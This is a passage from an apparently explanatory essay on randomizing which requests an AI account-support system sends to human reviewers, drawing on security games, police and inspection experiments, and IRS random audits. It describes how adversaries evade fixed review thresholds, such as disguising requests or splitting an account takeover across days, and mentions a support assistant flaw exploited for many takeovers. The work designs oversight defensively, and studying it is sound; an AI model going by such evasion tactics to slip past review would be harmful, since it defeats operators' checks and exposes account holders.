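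Braverman and Garg prove that if a random rule beats every fixed one, the decision-maker will be tempted to stop randomizing once people have responded to it. Their proof considers the people whom the rule accepts with a probability between zero and one, grouped by how they appear after any disguise. If most people with a given appearance are qualified, it is more accurate to accept them all, and if most are unqualified, to reject them all. The decision-maker is content to randomize only if qualified and unqualified people exactly balance. In that case, random acceptance is no more accurate than rejecting everyone with that appearance, and Braverman and Garg show that a fixed rule that rejects them all is at least as accurate as the random rule, even after people respond to the fixed rule.

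They mention two other obstacles to randomizing. The law may require that people with identical features get identical decisions. And where many institutions judge the same people, as in college admissions, each has little influence on whether applicants disguise themselves, and so little reason to accept the errors that randomizing brings. The legal objection applies less to random review than to random rejection, since an honest customer sent to a reviewer should still get the request approved.

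### Why the exact rate is fragile

Even a leader that keeps its promise can choose a rate that is too precise. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call a commitment unstable if the follower has another response that is just as good for the follower but worse for the leader. They prove that if both players' payoffs come from continuous probability distributions, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which is stable if it is a fixed choice and unstable if it is a mixture.

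In the Coast Guard table, the leader's best mixture is to play *a* exactly two-thirds of the time, which leaves the follower indifferent between *c* and *d*. The leader averages 4.67 if the follower chooses *d* but only 2.67 if the follower chooses *c*. This gap can't arise in a zero-sum game, because responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

Bulinski and colleagues also prove that the leader's possible loss is unlikely to be tiny compared with the range of payoffs. In the inspection game, it was 40 units per request.

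The theorem is a reason to avoid the exact best mixture, but not to avoid randomizing. In almost all games, the leader can get nearly the same payoff by moving slightly away from the point of indifference. But if the leader moves too little, a follower who doesn't care about small differences may still choose the response that hurts the leader. Bulinski and colleagues therefore recommend planning for followers who might choose any response close to their best one, although they note that methods for calculating such plans scale poorly.

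The calculation is easy for one band. Suppose thieves notice only differences of 0.2 or more. At a 30% review rate, a middle-band request is worth −0.2 to them, so the operator should review at least 30% instead of 25%. That takes 40 more reviews a day.

### Making the promise easier to keep

Selecting requests for review automatically at random and publishing a rate that outsiders can check both make it harder to drop reviews unnoticed. Randomly selected requests should also go into the same queue as suspicious ones, without a label, so that reviewers can't tell which ones they could safely skim.

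Braverman and Garg also propose giving the decision-maker less precise information. In their earlier example, half the population is qualified and disguise costs 0.5. Suppose that unqualified people look qualified half the time by chance, and that the decision-maker accepts everyone who looks qualified and rejects everyone else. Disguise would raise an unqualified person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, which is worth no more than it costs, so nobody uses it. The rule is right 75% of the time, the same as the random rule.

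This rule is stable. The decision-maker has no reason to change it, because two-thirds of the people who look qualified are qualified and none of the others are. The rule is fixed for the decision-maker, but people who consider a disguise still face a random result.

An operator could randomize escalation by adding noise to each risk score and sending every request above a fixed threshold to a person. The chance of review then rises gradually with the exact score. The software should discard the exact score, because otherwise someone will eventually suggest using it instead of the noisy one. It should also keep the same noise when somebody resubmits a request. But if adversaries aren't responding to the rule, the noise only makes the reviews less well targeted.

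Braverman and Garg find that noise can also make decisions fairer. In one of their models, two groups are equally qualified, but disguise is easier for one than for the other. The most accurate fixed rule is less accurate for the smaller group, whether disguise is easier or harder for its members. With enough noise, nobody uses a disguise, and the best rule is equally accurate for both groups.

### Certain review above a line, random review below it

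An operator can combine the two rules by sending a person every case above a severity line and a random sample of the rest. The operator can set that line using the comparison for irreversible actions. If one request in 10,000 is harmful whatever the review rate, and reviewers detect 80% of harmful requests, a person should read every request that could do more than 12,500 times as much harm as a review costs.

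Suppose the high band in the account-support example consists of requests to replace both the email address and the password, and the operator puts these above the line. With 600 reviews a day, it could divide them like this:

| Band | Review rate | Reviews a day | Value of a harmful request to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 200 | −2.4 |
| Middle | 30% | 240 | −0.2 |
| Low | 1.8% | 160 | 0.04 |

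The low band's rate is below its deterrence rate of about 3%, so thieves can still make a small profit there. In exchange, reviewers catch 80% of the harmful high-band requests from people whom no review rate deters, up from 50% when the high band's review rate was 62.5%. The middle band also has the margin that Bulinski and colleagues' argument requires.

The severity line has to depend on what a request would do, not on how suspicious it looks. Otherwise the drop from 100% to 30% gives thieves a strong reason to disguise their requests. A request worth 4 that passed for a middle-band one would still be worth 2.08 on average, so a thief would pay up to that much for the disguise. Thieves might also split a takeover into a new email address on Monday and a new password on Tuesday, so the operator should count recent changes to the same account together when deciding whether a request is above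 the line.

If a busy day brings 300 high-band requests instead of 200, the operator can cut 100 low-band reviews to cover the extra requests. A harmful request in the low band would then be worth about 0.08 to a thief. If there still aren't enough reviewers, the high-band requests should wait until someone can read them.

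## Did random checks work where they were tried?

Airport police, the US Coast Guard and transit police have used schedules produced by security games, and field experiments in India and Chile have tested unpredictable checks directly. The experiments support the claim that unpredictable checks work better than routine ones, but only for cases where people can learn where or when the checks happen and have a way around them. The evidence that security-game schedules deter terrorists comes from models and officials' judgement, because attacks are too rare to measure an effect. A trial on Los Angeles trains tested a security-game schedule in the field, but compared it with another random schedule rather than a routine one.

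### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), a program that schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and bomb-sniffing dog patrols in the eight terminals. ARMOR solves a Stackelberg game with several types of attacker, then draws each schedule at random from the resulting probabilities. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) believe it was the first program based on game theory to guide the daily work of a security force.

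Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day, moving it through a fixed, repeating sequence of roads (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*). Anyone who worked out the sequence knew which road would have the checkpoint on any date. Under ARMOR, checkpoints move during the day. But a larger security budget also allowed the police to run several at once, so comparing the airport before and after 2007 can't separate the effect of randomizing from the effect of having more checkpoints.

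In the model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams assigned to terminals uniformly at random. Taylor and colleagues calculated this using ARMOR's own payoffs and assuming an attacker who knows the probabilities and picks the best target. ARMOR's schedule is the best possible one under those assumptions, so it was bound to do better with equal numbers of dogs. But the size of the gap shows how much the police would lose by treating all terminals alike.

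In account support the gap is even wider. If the operator spread 600 reviews evenly over 10,000 requests, a high-band request would face a 6% review rate and be worth about 3.6 to a thief. Twelve reviews in the high band and none elsewhere would limit the thief to the same payoff. But both dog schedules were random, so comparing them supports weighting random checks toward what adversaries want, and doesn't show that a random schedule beats a fixed one.

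The payoffs came from interviews with security experts and could be wrong. To test how much this mattered, the researchers multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed slightly. This is weak evidence that the schedules can tolerate errors in the payoffs, because the best rates in a security game depend mainly on what the attacker stands to gain and lose, and the researchers did not change those numbers. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that other changes to the payoffs could alter the schedule in arbitrary ways.

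ARMOR's schedules were also tested on people in a laboratory game called "pirates and treasure". Paid subjects planned raids on gold that pirates were guarding, a stand-in for an attack on an airport terminal. The experimenters varied the payoffs and how much the subjects could learn about the pirates' strategy, from nothing to the exact probabilities. ARMOR's schedules did better for the defender than uniform random ones in every condition, often by a large margin. This supports the model's assumptions about how people choose targets, although Taylor and colleagues point out that laboratory subjects are a different population from real attackers.

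The evidence from the airport itself is thin. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 22 guns in one vehicle. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. There was no comparable figure from before 2007, and nobody knows how many weapons passed the checkpoints unnoticed. Perrault and colleagues report that seizures of firearms and drugs rose significantly after the police adopted ARMOR, but more checkpoints would probably have increased seizures under any schedule.

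The number of catches is also an ambiguous measure of success. Suppose that adversaries send 40 harmful middle-band requests a day whenever they expect to gain from it. Reviewers catch about four a day at a review rate of 13% and nearly eight at 24%. At 26% they catch none, because the adversaries have stopped. An operator who judged the three rates by catches would choose 24%, even though only 26% stops the abuse.

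To measure deterrence directly, the police would have to know how many attacks ARMOR deterred. Turning the system on and off on different days would help, but Taylor and colleagues describe that as impractical at best and unethical at worst. Security staff could pose as attackers, but such live exercises are expensive, hard to repeat and dangerous for the participants. It would be cheaper to compare the number of suspects stopped at checkpoints with the number stopped in other ways. If only the checkpoint number rose after 2007, that would suggest the checkpoints caused the rise. However, the arrest figures are sensitive, and researchers had no access to them.

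The remaining evidence is the opinion of the people who run the airport. A senior police officer told a Congressional hearing that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. A team of Israeli transport security experts judged ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences. The police could override its schedules but chose not to, and they kept using it for ten years. They evidently found it useful, but that may be partly because it saves their schedulers hours of work.

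Taylor and colleagues note that companies fighting fraud can more easily test what works, because attacks are frequent, staff can often tell afterwards which cases were fraudulent, and a company can try several rules on live data. The operator of an account-support system is in the same position and can measure how much abuse gets through under different review rates.

### Patrols in Boston harbour

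The Coast Guard released some data from before and after it adopted PROTECT, which has scheduled its Boston patrols since 2011. An and colleagues report that the old patrols followed a weekly pattern, with a peak on one day and very few visits on another. Crews visited valuable targets more often than lesser ones on some days and less often on others. Under PROTECT the quiet day disappeared, and the more valuable areas received more visits throughout the week. The Coast Guard had also merged its patrol areas into fewer, larger ones, so the counts for individual areas aren't comparable. Still, the data make it fairly clear that PROTECT changed the patrols as its designers intended.

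The deterrent effect of the new patrols is harder to judge. The Coast Guard formed a team of mock attackers to study the port as people with ties to al-Qaeda might see it. The team assessed the patrols before and after the change and found that their deterrent effect had increased, but An and colleagues give no figures. The team had also given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so it was partly assessing its own work.

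There were no documented reports of illicit activity in the port before PROTECT, but crews began to report some afterwards, with no more boats than before. Companies at the port said that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time". An and colleagues take both as signs of success. The reports may reflect better patrols, but they could also have come from the crews' new guidance or from more diligent record-keeping during a trial that everybody knew about.

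The Boston project also shows how random schedules can look broken to the people who use them. One user noticed that no patrol in a 60-day test had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and asked whether the program had a fault. With 60 patrols and 24 equally likely starting hours, any given hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up, so about two hours should be empty on average. The researchers wrote a layman's briefing on probability. Another user complained that patrols kept returning to the same area, but that area was worth about ten times as much as the areas they rarely visited. An operator that randomizes reviews should expect similar complaints and have an explanation ready, so that nobody changes the draw to correct a fault that isn't there.

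### Fare checks on Los Angeles trains

Fare dodgers are much more common than terrorists, which makes them better subjects for an experiment. Passengers on the Los Angeles Metro had to buy a ticket before boarding, but no gate stopped those who didn't. A 2007 report put the lost revenue at $5.6 million. Officers of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department checked tickets on trains and in stations.

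The first game-theoretic schedules for these officers failed because patrols were interrupted in four of five early trials, by events such as an arrest or a passenger who needed help. The officers then missed their train, and the rest of the schedule was useless. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues therefore built schedules that could restart from any station at any time, and put them on a smartphone (*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, 2014).

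They tested these schedules over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013 on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations. Each day two officers patrolled for up to two hours. On 11 days the officers followed a schedule from the game, which favours busy trains and stations. On the other 10 they followed a schedule in which each possible next step was equally likely. The officers weren't told which kind they had. The table gives averages for 30 minutes of patrolling.

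| | Game-theoretic schedule | Uniform random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Violations issued | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| All captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |

Captures were 63% higher under the game-theoretic schedule, and Delle Fave and colleagues found all four differences statistically significant. Their test treats each half-hour as an independent observation because the officers met different passengers each time. But half-hours on the same day had the same officers and similar crowds, so the effective sample size is probably closer to 21, the number of days, than to the 50 or so half-hours. The result is therefore less certain than the test implies.

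Officers could ask for a new starting point if they thought the current one was a waste of time. They did this on eight of the ten days with the uniform schedule and never with the game-theoretic one. The game-theoretic schedule therefore did better than a uniform schedule that officers had partly adjusted using their own judgement.

But the table also shows that the gain came almost entirely from checking more people. The game-theoretic schedule sent officers to places where they could check 59% more passengers in the same time. They caught 16.0% of the passengers they checked, compared with 15.7% under the other schedule. A team reviewing account changes can't make the same gain, because each review covers one request however busy the service is.

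The trial also did not test unpredictability. Delle Fave and colleagues ask whether officers who simply stood in the most crowded places would have done as well or better. They had no time to test this, and after the early failures the sheriff's department advised against any more tests of fixed schedules. With one team on the line for an hour or two a day, passengers also had little chance to learn the pattern and respond to it. A fixed patrol would presumably become easy to avoid over a year, but the experiment offers no evidence on how quickly.

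### Software against human planners

The same project tried its counter-terrorism schedules in a one-day exercise on a Los Angeles train line. About 80 security staff from several agencies guarded ten stations, following first a schedule written by experts from the sheriff's department and then one generated by the software. Each schedule ran for three hours outside the rush hour. Security experts at every station filled in a questionnaire every 30 minutes without knowing which schedule was in use.

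Two published accounts of this exercise differ. The longer one, in *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014), describes 14 teams, 12 hours and 11 statements for the experts to rate. A two-page abstract by the same researchers gives 23 teams, 8 hours and 12 statements. The longer account gives more hours because it includes a third session, which tested only whether officers could follow the software's schedule for longer and at busier times. Neither account explains the difference in the number of teams.

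The experts rated the software's schedule higher on every statement in the longer account, but only four of the 11 differences were statistically significant. Those four were on general statements, such as whether the patrols created a strong feeling of safety. The human schedule came first, so the officers may have worked together better by the afternoon, when they followed the software's schedule. With only one session for each schedule, there is no way to tell whether this explains the higher ratings.

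The differences between the schedules matter more than the ratings. Both schedules had 24 single-team patrols and six joint patrols. The software sent the most effective type of team to the most important stations and told each team which level of the station to patrol. The human planners did neither, and teams left to choose a level tended to choose the same one. Writing the human schedule also took a full day. This is decent evidence that software can coordinate 14 (or 23) teams better than human planners can, but it doesn't show whether the schedule should be random.

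### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

A large experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan came much closer to testing that. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, worked with the state police to find out how best to introduce checkpoints for drunk driving. In areas outside the experiment's crackdown, surveyors saw the police run a checkpoint on only seven of the 925 nights they spent there.

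The experiment covered 40 police stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011. The police first ranked the three best places in each station's area for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then assigned the stations at random to one of three policies:

- **Fixed.** Every checkpoint stood in the best place and, as far as possible, on the best day of the week.
- **Rotating.** Checkpoints moved among the three places on random days.
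- **None.** These stations served as the comparison group.

The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints from one to three a week, and the length of the crackdown from one month to three. Every checkpoint ran from 7 to 10 p.m. On average, officers stopped 106 vehicles and caught about two drunk drivers per checkpoint.

Across all stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% during the crackdown and the 90 days after it. Most of this came from the rotating checkpoints, where accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%. The effects of fixed checkpoints were much smaller and not statistically significant. (The manuscript's abstract gives the 17% and 25% as the effect of rotating checkpoints alone, as Banerjee and colleagues also did in the 2019 version, but the body of the 2024 manuscript gives them for both kinds together.)

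These percentages are based on small numbers. A typical comparison station had about one night-time accident a month, so a 35% fall means about one fewer accident every three months. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Some drivers may also have drunk earlier in the day instead. *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the study, reports that daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% where checkpoints rotated. The 2024 manuscript also reports a rise, but chance could explain it.

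Rotating checkpoints caught about 10% more drunk drivers per night than fixed ones, even though the fixed checkpoints stood in the best place for catching them. This difference isn't statistically significant. More frequent checking led to fewer catches per night at fixed checkpoints, but not at rotating ones. Drivers had evidently learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints, much as thieves learn to keep a request below a fixed threshold.

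Drivers seem to have learned this mainly by running into the police. If news had spread by word of mouth, catches should have dropped sharply in the days after each checkpoint, but Banerjee and colleagues found no particularly strong drop. People who attack online services would probably learn faster, because they trade tips in ways that drivers on rural roads apparently didn't.

#### Where the drunk drivers went

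In the week after the crackdown, the researchers asked every station to hold one more checkpoint at the second-best place, but only 109 did. Stations that had used rotating checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than the comparison group, and stations that had used fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer, even though they had never checked that road. If drivers had moved from the first road to the second, the stations with fixed checkpoints should have caught more drunk drivers there.

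Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which drivers choose roads partly to find out where the police are. A driver who meets a checkpoint on the main road concludes that a crackdown has begun and that the second road is probably risky too. Drivers expect less checking on the third road and change their minds about it quickly, so some try it, meet no police and keep using it. In the model's simulations, drunk driving on the third road soon recovers when checkpoints are fixed. The police planned no checkpoints on the third road in these areas, so the evidence for this recovery comes from the model, not from a count of drunk drivers.

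How readily offenders move elsewhere seems to depend on the offence. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in Bogotá where extra patrols on some streets appeared to push property crime elsewhere, but there was little sign that violent crime moved. An account thief who doesn't care which account they take can switch targets, as a burglar can, but a vengeful former partner has only one target.

#### What the comparison leaves open

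The rotating checkpoints covered three roads instead of one, and unlike the fixed checkpoints, they were unpredictable to drivers. The experiment didn't test checkpoints that covered all three roads in a regular order, say the first road every Monday and the second every Thursday, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from unpredictability and how much from covering more roads. For escalation to human review, the experiment is good evidence against leaving some kinds of case entirely unreviewed, but weaker evidence that the reviews have to be random.

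Some stations in the experiment used special teams from the district reserve. The police tracked these teams by GPS, and the teams had been told that good work might earn them a transfer out of an unpopular posting. On nights when a surveyor was watching, they caught between 1.1 and 1.4 more drunk drivers than ordinary officers did, a large increase on an average of about two. Yet accidents didn't fall by significantly more or less where they worked. The estimates may be too rough to detect a benefit, but the result is another reason not to judge checks by what they catch.

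#### Spread out or concentrated?

In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the best way to use 20 checkpoints in 120 days depends heavily on what drivers expect.

| Drivers' beliefs at the start | Best length of crackdown | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| The same, but the police announce the crackdown | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
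| Correct, from long experience of the police's policy | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

In Rajasthan, drivers expected crackdowns to end within days and thought the smaller roads were fairly safe from checks, so the police had to appear on all three roads for months to change their minds. Drivers who already knew the policy would need only a reminder that a crackdown was on, which the police could give most quickly on the busiest road. The best plan still keeps 10% of the checkpoints on the other two roads, because drivers would otherwise know those roads were safe and switch to them at once.

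These are simulations, and the experiment never tried the short, concentrated campaign. The last row in particular assumes that the beliefs of drivers with years of experience would match the police's plans exactly. The reasoning is still useful to an operator introducing random review. Adversaries won't know the review rates in the first months, so the operator may have to publish them, or review more than the deterrence rate requires, before abuse falls.

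### Fish sellers who learn

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial in Chile that tested whether the timing of inspections matters when sellers can hide what inspectors are looking for. The vendors in the trial sold hake illegally, and inspectors visited their markets on schedules that varied in predictability and frequency. Mystery shoppers checked every day whether vendors were still selling the fish. Unlike the evaluations in Los Angeles and Boston, the trial therefore had a measure of illegal sales that didn't depend on what the inspectors found.

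Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones, which agrees with the theory. But more frequent visits worked less well, although the researchers had expected them to stop vendors from shifting their sales to other days or other markets. According to a summary of *Slippery Fish* published by the Cato Institute, vendors who were visited frequently appear to have learned the inspectors' routines sooner, and they responded by hiding and freezing more of the fish.

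This seems to contradict the deterrence formula because the formula treats the detection rate as fixed, so a higher review rate always deters more. In Chile, the detection rate evidently fell as vendors gained experience. Suppose an operator doubles its review rate from 15% to 30%, and adversaries learn so much from the extra reviews that reviewers recognise only 35% of harmful requests instead of 80%. The chance of being caught then falls from 12% to 10.5%.

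In Rajasthan, by contrast, J-PAL reports that rotating checkpoints prevented more accidents as they became more frequent, although Banerjee and colleagues consider their estimates too noisy to show much about the shape of this relationship. One likely reason for the difference is that a drunk driver can't do much about a breathalyser, whereas a fish seller can hide the hake. Someone telling a false story to a reviewer is more like the fish seller, so an operator should be careful about how much each review reveals. A refusal that lists the details that gave the story away will help the next thief write a better one, although honest customers need some explanation.

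The researchers also tried to reduce sales through an information campaign for consumers. In the 2019 version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak report that the campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. It was also easier to run, and the government chose to expand it. The campaign targeted demand, so it lowered the adversary's gain instead of raising the chance of being caught. An account-support operator could similarly block password resets through a newly added email address for a few days, which would make a successful takeover worth less.

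### More audits or random audits?

Two well-known studies of corruption often come up as evidence for random audits, but neither compares random audits with predictable ones.

The first trial took place in Indonesia, where villages were building roads with public money. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in villages chosen at random from more than 600, and told them so in advance. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and he compared this with what the village said it had spent. The audits cut the missing share of spending by eight percentage points. This is strong evidence that more auditing reduces theft. But the chosen villages were certain to be audited, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of a 25% or 50% chance of an audit, which an operator choosing a review rate would want to know.

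Certain audits also failed to stop the theft altogether, as one would expect if auditors missed some of it or the penalties were small.

Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with others that had not. They found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to officials' greater fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences, a conclusion that depends on their model of how politicians behave.

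Because a lottery chose the municipalities, the 8% is a credible estimate of the effect of having been audited. But municipalities in both groups knew that the lottery could pick them. If that knowledge reduced corruption equally in both groups, the comparison would miss the reduction. The study therefore measures how officials respond to an audit they have experienced, while random escalation relies mostly on people responding to the possibility of a future review.

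## What do random reviews show, and what do they cost?

Random reviews are useful even if nobody is trying to evade the system, because they show the operator what a threshold misses. Reviewers who read only the requests above a set risk score learn how many of those were harmful and nothing about the rest. The operator might find that a third of the reviewed requests were harmful but couldn't tell whether reviewers had seen most of the abuse or a tenth of it.

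Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. If a judge keeps someone in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court. A program that predicts missed court dates can therefore be trained only on the people judges released. In medicine, a closely related problem has an older name, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1983 paper on how a diagnostic test's measured accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the examination that settles whether they are ill.

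Operators learn of some cases they miss when victims complain, but complaints can be slow. Meta took about six weeks to identify the flaw in its support assistant. If the more than 20,000 takeovers were spread evenly over that time, there were about 460 a day. Randomly reviewing 1% of password resets would have shown a person four or five takeovers a day, on average.

### Weighting each case by its review rate

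Statistical corrections often can't repair selective labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this holds even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. They propose using the experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps. For an operator with a threshold, that could mean assuming that low-score requests are harmless because the system has always treated them as harmless, which is the assumption that needs testing.

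*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the available labels are enough. Among cases that look alike in the records, the choice of which to label must be unrelated to the outcome. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being labeled. A fixed threshold fails the second condition, while a random draw with a known, positive review rate for every case meets both.

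The operator can then estimate the total number of harmful requests by weighting each one that reviewers find by 1 divided by its review rate. For example, a harmful request with a 25% review rate counts as four if it is reviewed, so on average it counts once. Survey statisticians have used this method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since the 1950s.

Suppose the account-support operator uses the deterrence rates, and reviewers find 62 harmful requests in a day.

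| Band | Review rate | Harmful requests found | Each one counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 2 | 33 | 66 |
| Middle | 25% | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| High | 62.5% | 50 | 1.6 | 80 |

The estimate is 186 recognisable harmful requests, or about 232 after dividing by the 80% detection rate. Only two of the 62 discoveries came from the low band, but it accounts for more than a third of the estimated total.

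The system has to record the review rate in effect at each draw. For example, if an input stays selected once it has been drawn, its rate on later submissions is 1, so each later harmful copy counts as one.

One day's estimate is also imprecise. Each extra harmful request that reviewers find in the low band adds 33 to the estimated total. If they find two, the 95% confidence interval for that band runs from fewer than ten recognisable harmful requests to more than 200.

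### When reviewers find nothing

If reviewers find nothing harmful in the 274 random reviews in the low band, the operator can be 95% confident that they would recognise harm in less than about 1.1% of the band's 9,000 requests, or about 99 requests. This limit comes from the chance of finding no harm in 274 reviews, which is (1 − s)²⁷⁴ if reviewers would recognise harm in a share s of all low-band requests. That chance falls to 5% when s is about 3/274, or 1.1%. Allowing for harmful requests that reviewers would read but not recognise raises the limit to about 1.4%, or 123 requests.

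One day's result isn't very reassuring, but the evidence accumulates. After 30 days without a discovery, the limit is about four harmful requests a day, if the mix of requests hasn't changed. If a fixed threshold left the low band unreviewed, the number could be anything from zero to 9,000, and another month of reviews above the threshold would not narrow that range.

The limit depends on the detection rate. If reviewers recognise 20% of harmful requests instead of 80%, the limit on the share after one clean day rises to about 5.5%. If a new trick fools every reviewer, the sample provides no limit on how often it is used. A clean sample also doesn't show that the operator can stop reviewing, since the reviews may be deterring thieves.

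Reviewers can read random requests after the system has acted on them, which delays no one and teaches them much the same thing as reviewing beforehand. This is too late to block a harmful request, so it isn't escalation, but it suits low-risk or reversible actions where the operator mainly wants to know what the system is missing.

### How tax authorities use random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducts operational audits of returns that look wrong. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, drawn at different rates from different groups of taxpayers, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. These random audits come close to a line-by-line check of the whole return. The IRS also uses the results to train a scoring model that helps select returns for operational audits, so the model can learn about kinds of evasion it would never have flagged.

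The estimate from these audits depends heavily on what examiners miss. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the audits for 2014 to 2016 implied that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year. The IRS then compared examiners who had audited similar returns and estimated what the best of them would have found. This raised the figure to $278 billion, which implies that ordinary examiners detect only about half of the underreported tax. For sole proprietors, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion.

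The adjustment could be too low, because it misses anything that no examiner can find, or too high, because it treats an examiner's false alarms as evasion that others overlooked. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers identified different potential problems than the program's usual examiners did. IRS officials told GAO that they can't easily test the adjustment because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

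An AI operator can estimate how often a reviewer recognises harmful requests by giving the same requests to a second reviewer, with neither seeing the other's answers. If the second reviewer recognises 40 harmful requests and the first recognised 32 of those, the first reviewer's detection rate is about 80%. This estimate is too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same harmful requests.

Random audits have also proved easy to cut. The program sampled about 45,000 returns for 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2007 to 2014, but only 3,400 for 2016. The IRS blames declining resources, and its officials expect the sample to stay at about 4,000. Going from 14,200 returns to 4,000 nearly doubles the margin of error if nothing else changes. It also leaves few returns from some groups. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low earners and now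 includes fewer than 500.

The IRS now uses AI models to help draw the sample, so that it can get more from fewer audits. The 2021 design included 1,500 returns from random draws in which every return had a chance, and 2,500 for which the models predicted a large correction. GAO found that the IRS had not fully documented how the models worked. In March 2026, GAO also reported that the IRS research group had lost 63 people who worked on AI, according to MeriTalk.

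### Can one set of audits do both jobs?

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with the IRS, tested whether the same audits could both recover money and estimate evasion. The researchers replayed research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited taxpayers as the whole population. Each year a program could select 600 returns from more than 10,000, almost the same proportion as in the account-support example. It received the results a year later and then estimated the average underpayment. The researchers repeated this 20 times with different subsets of the data.

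Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, predicts the correction for each return and groups the returns by predicted risk. It picks a group at random, favouring the riskier ones, and then picks a return at random from that group. Because each return has a known chance of selection, the program can weight the results as above.

| How the program chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
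|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predictions, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is how much they varied between runs. Choosing only the highest predictions recovered the most money but gave a biased estimate. Adding a modest random share cut the bias by more than half and reduced revenue by about 5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

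Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bin sampling because public agencies often need an estimate with guaranteed zero bias. But it is a poor choice for a single year. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, is about 25% for this version of adaptive bin sampling and about 10% for the mostly predicted selection, which uses a model instead of weighting to make its estimate. The weighted estimate does better when an operator can average many periods, because averaging reduces random errors but not bias. If daily errors were independent and as large as these yearly ones, the weighted estimate's typical error would fall to about 4.5% after a month, while the model-based estimate would still have a bias of 6.1%.

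The replay shows that an operator with a good risk score can learn what the score misses without catching much less. It can't show deterrence, because the taxpayers had already filed their returns and couldn't respond to the new selection.

### What honest people pay

Most people selected at random for review have done nothing wrong. At the deterrence rates, 274 of the 600 daily reviews go to low-band requests. Someone who makes ten such requests a year has about a one in four chance of being reviewed at least once. How long they wait depends mainly on how the operator manages the queue. A reviewer may also read private messages or ask for an identity document.

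Taxpayers face the same burden on a larger scale. In the replay, 53% of fully random audits found almost nothing, compared with 37% of audits chosen for the highest predictions. Henderson and colleagues note that people can see such an audit as unfair and may comply less afterwards. The IRS tried early on to limit the intrusion. *Tax Administration*, a 2003 report on the first research audits, says examiners closed some of the randomly selected cases without contacting the taxpayer. An account-support reviewer could likewise check the login history first and question the customer only if something looked wrong.

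False accusations are a more serious drawback. Suppose one low-band request in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers mistake 1% of harmless requests for harmful ones. With 274 reviews a day, they would catch a harmful request about once every five days and wrongly accuse nearly three honest people every day. More than nine accusations in ten would be false. Once there are just enough reviews to deter gaming, more reviews mostly add false accusations, which is why Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare is highest at that level.

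The operator could require a second reviewer to agree before it closes an account. If the two make mistakes independently, they wrongly condemn one honest request in 10,000, compared with one in 100 for a single reviewer. But they agree to condemn only 64% of harmful requests, so fewer thieves lose their accounts. The first reviewer can still block the request while the second decides.

### Reviewers miss what they rarely see

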